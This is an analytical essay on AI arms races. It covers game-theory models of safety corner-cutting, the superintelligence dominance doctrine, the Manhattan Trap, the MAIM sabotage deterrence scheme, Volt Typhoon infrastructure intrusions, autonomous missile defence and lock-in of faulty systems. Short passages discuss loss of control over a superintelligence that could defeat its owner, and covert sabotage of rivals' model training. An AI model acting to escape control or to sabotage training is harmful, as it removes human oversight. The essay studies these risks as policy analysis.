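In both of these models, everyone has to build something. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), states can wait instead. The paper uses "AI weapons" in a broad sense that includes cyberattacks and intelligence analysis as well as drones.

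In one model, two states learn about a technology over many periods. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has some chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. Because e is always less than 1, both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

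In this model, making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. Suppose enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and every all-out deployment has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Both states can then hold back. The leader waits until it has mastered the technology, and if the laggard catches up first, they both deploy only the modest version. With the other numbers in Stafford and colleagues' example, the total chance of disaster comes to about 4 per cent.

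Now suppose that engineers cut the risk of an all-out deployment from 25 to 15 per cent. Both states find this risk acceptable and deploy their most powerful versions straight away, so the total chance of disaster rises to about 16 per cent. Even if the engineers cut the deployment risk to 6 per cent, the total would still be higher than at the start.

Making a technology safer can encourage states to deploy more powerful versions of it, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. This happens only if the states were holding back because of the danger. If they are already deploying the most powerful version they have, making it safer makes everyone safer. Bitter rivals are more likely to be in that position, so safety research is more likely to backfire between states that are only mildly hostile. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which they thought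 major powers had so far avoided for fear of terrible mistakes. If a targeting system's error rate were halved, a government might decide to field it, and the system might then cause more errors in total than if it had stayed unused.

I would be easy to read too much into this, since the effect depends on where the threshold for deployment happens to lie.

A small improvement may lead a government to deploy, while a large one would make the deployment worthwhile.

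The other main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a state that has fallen behind waits until it has caught up if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance. If enmity is high and the state is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the closest races are the most dangerous, because only the highest score can win and level teams keep undercutting each other on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* a state can win from behind, so being level gives it no special reason to undercut. A state that has caught up also knows more than it did as a laggard, so it can get the same performance at less risk.

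### Copying whoever does best

Real organisations often imitate successful competitors instead of calculating an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of 100 AI developers who race in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some follow them in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. Developers tend to switch to strategies that have earned more than their own.

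A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, while an unsafe one works s times as fast and needs only W/s. Developers earn some income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. But a developer who is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that loses them everything.

If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way, and the outcome depends on two thresholds:

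- Developers as a group do better when all are safe if p > 1 − 1/s.
- Safe behaviour spreads through the population if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger keeps developers careful without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but they copy the careless winners. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and it grows as more teams join the race. They argue that regulation would do harm below 0.33, because speed is worth the risk there.

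"Better off" in that last conclusion refers only to the developers' average payoff. The results for short races held up when Han and colleagues had racers share the damage from a setback, but the model includes no payoff for people outside the race who might be hurt. A 30 per cent chance of disaster may therefore be a good bet for a drone manufacturer even when it would be terrible for the people in a town below.

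In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, so careful developers do better unless the risk of a setback and the chance of being caught are both low. Believing that the finish is near can therefore itself make carelessness advantageous, whether the goal is a more capable AI model or lasting military superiority.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. The short race in Han's model is a prisoner's dilemma at some levels of risk but not at others. The tables below use a speed advantage of 1.5 and show payoffs in units of B/W, the prize (B) divided by the number of rounds (W). The first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

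With a setback risk of 50 per cent:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.75 |
| **A is unsafe** | 0.75, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

If player B is safe, player A gets 0.75 by being unsafe and 0.50 by being safe. If B is unsafe, A gets 0.375 by being unsafe and nothing by being safe. A does better by being unsafe whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up with 0.375 when they could each have had 0.50 by being safe.

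With a setback risk of 70 per cent:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.45 |
| **A is unsafe** | 0.45, 0 | 0.225, 0.225 |

Now A does best by matching B. This is a stag hunt, named after a story where hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Both players prefer the safe outcome, and neither would abandon it alone. But A does better by being safe only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that B will be safe too. At a setback risk of 90 per cent, it would need to be only about 18 per cent sure.

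The two games require different kinds of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains 0.25 by breaking a promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its promise, so an agreement needs inspections and an expected penalty larger than that gain. In the stag hunt, each side will keep the agreement as long as it believes the other will, so inspections serve to reassure both sides, who may never need to impose a penalty. Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model. When the temptation to trade safety for performance was moderate, states were willing to hold back if and only if they expected their rival to do the same.

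In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five factors that help AI companies cooperate, and each corresponds to something in these tables. One is trust, the probability that A assigns to B being safe. The others are a larger reward when both are safe (the 0.50), a smaller loss for a company that is safe alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 0.75), and a worse result when both are careless (the 0.375). Lowering the 0.75 below 0.50 is enough to turn the first game into the second.

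Some researchers have modelled agreements. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends the work on short races. In its model, punishing every risk-taker can hold back useful innovation, but letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise, and punishing only those who break it, gave good results in all the scenarios tested. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact between states that can enforce itself because the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

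Repeating the game can also help, because a player who cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds. Dasdan (2025), in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, sets out the usual conditions: the players must be patient, the game must have no known end, and each player must be able to see what the other does. He argues that AI development fails these conditions, which makes coordination harder than it was for nuclear weapons. He has a good point about visibility, since a rival's software is difficult to inspect. But his framework also applies only if each side does better by being careless, whatever the other side does. That holds in the first table but not in the second, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster precisely enough to tell 50 per cent from 70.

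### Does safety always slow a team down?

The results of these models depend mainly on the assumption that safety precautions reduce speed. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, but this is easy to change. If each unit of safety instead reduces speed by q units, the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(qe), again with a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity, safety is 0.2 when q is 1, 0.4 when q is 0.5, and 1 when q is 0.2. Reducing q therefore raises safety as much as reducing enmity by the same proportion. If q is zero or negative, so that precautions have no effect on speed or even increase it, there is no reason to cut them.

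Precautions sometimes improve performance, as when thorough testing gives an army a more reliable weapon. The models apply only to the precautions that remain after a team has done everything that improves performance. For a weapon, these might include a pause for a human to confirm the target, or months of trials for a rare situation that may never arise. The amount of extra precaution differs from system to system and can't be determined from any of the models.

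The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful for most military technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states developing a new fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because coming second does them little harm. In the model, this corresponds to low enmity and therefore high safety. Most military uses of AI look more like a new fighter jet than a single invention that ends the competition. The models predict the most danger from a technology whose first owner could dominate everyone else, but leaders who wrongly believe they are in such a race will behave the same way as leaders who really are.

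Competition can even reward safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that companies already have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people can sue, and regulators can impose penalties. Where these pressures work, a company that skimps on safety loses business to safer competitors. They work badly if buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, if the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or if the law is years behind the technology. Buyers also have to care enough about safety to pay for it. When Ford sold seat belts as an optional extra, few customers chose them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield still conclude that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

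Commanders fear faulty weapons, so rival manufacturers have good reason to offer an army drones that don't crash or fire on friendly forces. They have much less reason to protect civilians where the army fights, because those civilians don't choose the weapon and can rarely sue its maker.

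## Why does the aim of dominance add to the danger?

If the United States and China each want forces strong enough to make an attack on them hopeless, rough parity satisfies both. But only one of them can be superior. A government that wants lasting superiority has to keep hurrying even when nobody threatens it, and its rival has to resist or accept permanent weakness.

The aim of dominance also makes losing worse, which raises what the race models call enmity. A competitor has far more enmity if it expects the winner to rule the world than if it expects the winner to sell more software. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, doubling enmity can halve the leader's safety.

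The prospect of total victory comes up mainly in arguments about general-purpose AI models, and much less in arguments about drones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means one that far surpasses them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will overpower everyone else. On this view, the first to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.

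### How a few months might become decisive

As Amadori and colleagues set it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems take over most or all of the research that improves AI, so human researchers no longer limit its pace.
2. The same systems ease shortages of computing power and energy, for example by designing better chips.
3. The first developer to reach this stage pulls away, even if it began only slightly ahead.
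4. It uses its models to produce new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces, or missile defences that make those forces useless.
5. It stops every other AI programme, by threat or by attack.

The third step depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two developers improve at the same exponential rate, with one of them L months ahead. If capability doubles every d months, the leader's system is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the other. With a three-month lead, it is 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, 8 times if it doubles every month, and 64 times if it doubles twice a month. Nobody has a unit of capability for converting a factor of 8 into military advantage. The other developer still reaches the leader's present level three months later, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. A rival who understands this can't safely wait to see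 what the leader does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought that a lead of only months could decide the outcome. In his view, robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, so even a nuclear arsenal would not protect a country that had fallen behind. He wanted Washington to offer China a deal once an American victory was certain, with a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

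Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped they could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, and called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei wanted to protect democracies from dictatorships, but leaders in Beijing or Moscow would mainly notice the aim of a permanent lead. Katzke and Futerman say in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

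According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Washington policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

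Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment, whereas a country in a close race could not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model partly supports him, since a bigger lead allows the leader to be safer. But the leader has to want to use the lead that way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt the rest of the plan would work, because China would have to let the United States finish without attacking, and then either give in to intimidation or lose its government with no more harm than Americans could accept.

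### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumptions that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They add that capability would have to leap ahead very fast, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and that the new system would have to neutralise nuclear weapons.

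If all this is true, an American project close to completion threatens to leave China defenceless. China then has reason to attack data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid this, and find a problem with each:

- China may not realise what superintelligence could do. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
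- The United States could keep the project secret. But a project of that size would use enormous amounts of power and equipment, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China may expect to win. In that case the race is close, and the Americans have no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese agents can steal the research, China keeps pace and the United States gains little from its effort. If they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

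A country that avoided war would still have to control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman say the racers' own assumptions increase the danger of losing control, since a system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's, but they don't estimate how likely this is. The very fast progress that makes a lead decisive also leaves little time to invent new methods of control when the old ones stop working. Even if the system obeyed orders, the company or agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, and might use that advantage to stage a coup.

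Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their text, are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than about 11 per cent. But if winning alone were worth 11 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. A leader who trusts the engineers and doubts that China would dare to attack may well value winning that highly.

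Another example shows how a government could race while fully aware of the danger. Suppose American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. They also believe there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't, and they regard Chinese dominance as equally bad. On those figures, they will build it. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent, so a way to verify that China was not doing so could persuade them to hold back.

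The argument works well against someone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive, but less well against someone who thinks it only possible that it would be and wants insurance. It also assumes that rivals take the threat seriously. Rendall and colleagues think that officials with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but players in a war game risk nothing by starting a war.

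### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, proposed to make use of the danger of attack in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is meant to work like this:

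1. States spy on one another's most advanced AI projects.
2. If one state appears to be making a bid for sole control of superintelligence, the others treat it as a threat to their survival. If the bid succeeds, it leaves them at that state's mercy, and if it fails, everyone may lose control of the result.
3. They sabotage the project, at first covertly, for instance by tampering with the training of a model. If that fails, they can move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.
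4. Every state expects this response, so none makes the bid.

To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance what they would do at each stage. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and giving rivals some way to check what goes on inside them. They are worried about the alternative. During the Cold War some people said "Better dead than Red", and in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. (The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb, saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.)

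Critics doubt that the threat would be credible or that the sabotage would work. One such reply is Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

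MAIM is also harder to time than nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that nobody can overlook. A state has to act before superintelligence exists, so it needs to recognise the last safe moment. In their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often work identically, so inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman disagree, at least about superintelligence, and expect such a project to look quite different from civilian uses of AI. They may be right about a dedicated government programme, but they are less convincing about a company that trains its most powerful models in the data centres that serve its customers.

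Even ordinary security measures complicate the scheme. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack. A company that secures its data centre against thieves also makes it harder to sabotage, and a nervous rival could take this as a sign of preparing to bid for dominance. Mueller adds that many attacks could remain secret, so the victim might not know whom to punish, or might blame the wrong country.

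Still, people close to government take such ideas seriously. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also advises them to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

### Is a slow approach more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, while nobody knows how far anyone else has got. States that can't judge a rival's capabilities assume the worst, and some may decide to strike before they fall further behind. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A fast move to AGI would shorten the uncertain period, provided governments could follow one another's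 progress.

Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders avoid war. She imagines it forecasting the economic effects of sanctions, for example, or whether a blockade would lead to fighting. If rival governments ran their plans through similar simulations, they might at least agree on a move's likely effects. She concedes that the forecasts could be wrong and that leaders might trust them too much.

Her conclusion depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments can see test results and estimate how much computing power their rivals use. But she acknowledges that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also acknowledges that China might prefer secrecy. Governments that seek dominance have especially little reason to show a rival how close they are to achieving it.

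The Cold War parallel is also weaker than it looks. The United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949, so most of the crises that Kreps lists came after the new weapon had arrived. The history supports inspection more than speed. The missile gap ended because the United States learned from satellites and a spy what missiles the Soviet Union had, which did not require either side to build missiles faster.

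Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the chapter that follows that fast competition is itself the main danger. Developers can't yet reliably understand or control their most capable models, and being first brings large rewards, so they cut corners. He expects the consequences to get worse as governments adopt the technology for national security. Bureaucracy and caution may slow them at first, but he thinks no state will tolerate much delay while its rivals move ahead.

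Brundage also describes two ways haste could start a war. In what he calls a "flash war", automated forces would enter the runaway escalation that Scharre compares with a flash crash. In a pre-emptive war, a government would attack because it believed a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear forces. The superpowers needed years of diplomacy and strategic thinking to reach a fairly stable balance in the Cold War. AI could change the balance in weeks or months, and existing hotlines might be too slow.

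The two papers disagree less about openness than their titles suggest. Brundage thinks outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. It is harder for them to tell who is using the chips or for what, and a better training method can get more out of the same hardware. He wants common safety standards with independent checks. The volume's editors say the disagreement is partly about whether competition makes openness less likely, and Brundage has the better argument on that point.

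The two also expect AGI at different times. In 2025 Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AGI within a decade. If AGI is that close, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody races, and Kreps's case for speeding up is weaker.

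### Would a lead be decisive at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI on which most of this debate depends. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and learning to use them. Methods can improve suddenly, but product development and adoption usually take decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity produced little visible gain in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

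Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay with AI. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Where errors can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow progress further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn by crashing. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would have no immediate consequences for businesses or governments, which would still need many other innovations to make use of it.

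On this view, a six-month lead in building models doesn't give a country a six-month lead in power. Its rivals may catch up on the technology while it is still working out how to use it, and a slower country that uses AI well could overtake it. CNAS similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks for it and do them at a reasonable cost. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI development has no clear finish line, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

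Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, however, and several of the constraints they describe are weaker in war. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool faces regulators and lawsuits, but an army that is losing may accept almost anything. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, says that Ukrainian drone makers measure their product cycles in weeks because they hear directly from units at the front. Believers in a decisive advantage also argue that the delay in factories and offices will shrink if AI can itself design the products and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and some knowledge comes only from slow experiments on real people.

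In the collection that also includes Kreps and Brundage, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the nuclear part of the argument. To disarm a nuclear power, a country would have to destroy or block nearly all of its rival's weapons at the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon therefore doubts that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, Katzke and Futerman's second condition is not met, and states lose their main reason to race.

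Leaders can believe in a decisive advantage that doesn't exist, and act on that belief. Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Scepticism about superintelligence therefore makes the race less dangerous only if the leaders of both countries share it.

Ferguson wants the West to compete hard for a more ordinary kind of superiority in military AI, one that doesn't rely on a sudden leap to superintelligence. He thinks that power will depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, data from real battles and the political will to replace old weapons. In his view, China would gain most, although it lacks battle data because it has not fought a war since 1979. He rejects mutual restraint because states can easily hide software. This contest is closer to the race to build a better fighter jet, where a state can survive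 coming second, so the models predict less pressure to cut corners. The pressure would grow if either side started to believe that drones and AI would soon put the other at its mercy.

### Is China pursuing the same goal?

There is little public evidence that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, which is the assumption behind the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues add that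 some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

A more cautious August 2026 report from CNAS says that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. A commentary in Asia Times says China's emphasis is instead on putting AI to work quickly in factories, logistics, city services and schools. An article in The Wire China says flatly that China is not currently racing towards AGI, and that there is strong interest there in cooperating on risks.

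Some evidence does suggest that China may be interested in superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, among the firms that explicitly aim for it. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A company's ambition isn't a national plan, but American policy also grew partly out of what technology companies wanted. Whether the Chinese armed forces seek superiority in autonomous weapons is a separate question, since a government could want that without caring about AGI.

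A lack of public evidence can't rule out a secret programme to build superintelligence, since a government running one would try to hide it. US Air Force officers reasoned this way about Soviet missiles in 1960 and wrongly concluded that many were hidden. A superintelligence project would probably be harder to hide than a missile, because it would need so many chips and so much electricity. Finding no sign of one is therefore some evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

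American behaviour is inconsistent too. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the Pentagon has a plan for "drone dominance", but his administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government sure it was racing for control of the world would hardly do that. Katzke and Futerman observed in December 2024 that Washington still mainly wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

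Chinese leaders, who have read the same speeches, may not find the distinction reassuring. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, its leaders may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that there is a race.

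## How does dependence on infrastructure encourage autonomy and prevent withdrawal?

Power, water, communications and banking all run on networked computers, and even a government that isn't competing with anyone has reason to let machines defend them. Once machines do the work, people forget how to do it without them, so a faulty system becomes harder to remove. The data centres that run AI are also becoming infrastructure that governments want to protect and their enemies want to destroy.

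### Hackers in the power grid

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group working for the Chinese state. The NSA (2024), America's electronic intelligence agency, and other US agencies jointly warned that the group had broken into the computer networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed inside some of them for years. The agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, because its targets did not fit ordinary spying.

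A takedown in December 2023 disabled one of Volt Typhoon's networks of hijacked devices, but the group had already started to build another, which researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), the hackers hid behind chains of hijacked equipment. In the early chains, they used home and office devices for a single session, then restored them to their original state. They also attacked the software that administrators use to run a whole network, so that one break-in could give them control of everything the software managed.

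*Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon hackers used Silent Train to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources saying the operation affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) cites court records showing that in August 2026 federal authorities disrupted another China-backed campaign, which had targeted power companies and government agencies for years.

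These intrusions are well documented, but they are weaker evidence for autonomous defence than they seem. Hackers who wait in a network for years leave people years in which to find them. Speed matters more when a software flaw becomes public and defenders have to repair it before anyone uses it. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said that one group attacks such flaws within 48 hours and then passes its access to hackers linked to Volt Typhoon, according to a news report that SoylentNews reposted. He added that in 2025 those hackers had reached the systems that control utilities' industrial processes. (Dragos sells protection against attacks like these, so it gains if the threat sounds serious.)

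A well-staffed company can fix an urgent flaw in two days, but that is very little time for the small rural utilities described in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). Some of them supply important military bases and have one person working on IT. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell that hackers have probably already entered infrastructure networks and are waiting to act at a time they choose. Such utilities may want autonomous defences mainly because they have too few staff, rather than because people are slow. In principle, they could instead hire more staff or disconnect their most important controls from outside networks.

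Reaction time would matter most once an attack had started. The United States has little experience of that stage because it has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. Fitzsimmons credits this to prevention by utilities and government agencies.

AI could shorten the time available to respond to an attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency, thinks it could greatly increase the speed and scale of attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises New York Times reporting. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, has warned that the most capable models could accelerate both attack and defence. These are officials' expectations. Tests on practice networks can measure how well a model breaks in, but the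 case for removing people depends on how fast an attack would spread through a real utility and how much damage it would do before anyone could respond.

Power grids have used automatic protection for about a century. Protective relays disconnect a line within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault, too fast for a person to approve. Each relay has a single function, and engineers can predict what it will do. Even so, relays helped spread the 2003 blackout, because each line they disconnected pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

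An AI agent that can cut off users, change security settings and shut down machines can make many more kinds of mistakes than a relay. It also needs broad authority over the network, so an intruder who took control of it would gain the same kind of power that Volt Typhoon got from administrators' software.

### Ninety seconds to hit a missile

Hiring more people cannot extend the time available to intercept a missile. On 19 May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that a space-based interceptor could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to an opinion column in The Cipher Brief. The interceptor would be part of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, and Michael said it had "an autonomous element". Later in its flight the missile could release decoys and several munitions,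 giving the defender many more objects to track and hit.

Detection, decision and interception must all fit within those 90 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors need 30 seconds to detect the launch and work out the missile's course, and that the interceptor needs 45 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 15 seconds for a decision, which is too little time to find out whether the launch was a test or to consult the president. Someone would have to decide in advance which launches the machine may attack.

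The link between dependence and autonomy is much stronger for the shield than for the grid, because a slower system would miss. The shield need not be unsafe, since it would aim at objects rather than people, and a government could keep its automatic mode off except in a crisis. But it would shoot at something that had just left the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and if it misidentified a satellite launch as an attack, it could start the war it is meant to prevent.

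Michael was describing a capability he hoped for, which no one had tested. He used the example to argue that the Pentagon needed to update its rules on autonomous weapons to allow for systems with different levels of risk.

### The rising cost of switching off

An operator that has handed a job to a machine may later discover a serious fault in it, but keep using it because removing it would cost too much. This is called lock-in. A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how it can happen even when everyone acts sensibly.

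Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid, and engineers find a fault with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected cost is $100 million a year. The operator should remove the system if going back to manual control would cost $20 million a year in wages and lost efficiency, but keep it if going back would cost $500 million, even though the fault is the same.

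In general, withdrawal makes sense if

p × L > C,

where p is the yearly probability of the loss, L is its size and C is the yearly cost of doing without the system. The lowest risk that justifies withdrawal is therefore C/L. Now suppose that C starts at $20 million and rises by 25 per cent a year, as experienced staff retire and other equipment comes to rely on the system:

| Years since adoption | Yearly cost of withdrawal | Lowest yearly risk that justifies withdrawal |
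|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | 0.2% |
| 5 | $61 million | 0.6% |
| 10 | $186 million | 1.9% |
| 15 | $568 million | 5.7% |

The operator should withdraw the system if engineers find the fault in the first seven years, and tolerate the fault if they find it later.

The operator could have avoided this by keeping a fallback. Suppose spending $5 million a year on drills and manual controls would have held the cost of withdrawal at $20 million a year. After 15 years the drills would have cost $75 million. If the fault then turned up, the operator could withdraw for $25 million a year, drills included, and avoid an expected loss of $100 million a year, for a net saving of $75 million a year. But a manager looking for savings in year three sees only an expense that has never been useful.

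Operators may also ignore losses that fall on others. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion loss, its own expected cost is $10 million a year, and it would keep the faulty system even if withdrawing it cost only $20 million.

The example is too simple in some ways. Accidents also happen under manual control, and a country might well pay more than $100 million a year to eliminate a small risk of catastrophe. The example also shows only that lock-in could happen. To know how common it is, we would need data on how quickly the cost of withdrawal rises in real control rooms.

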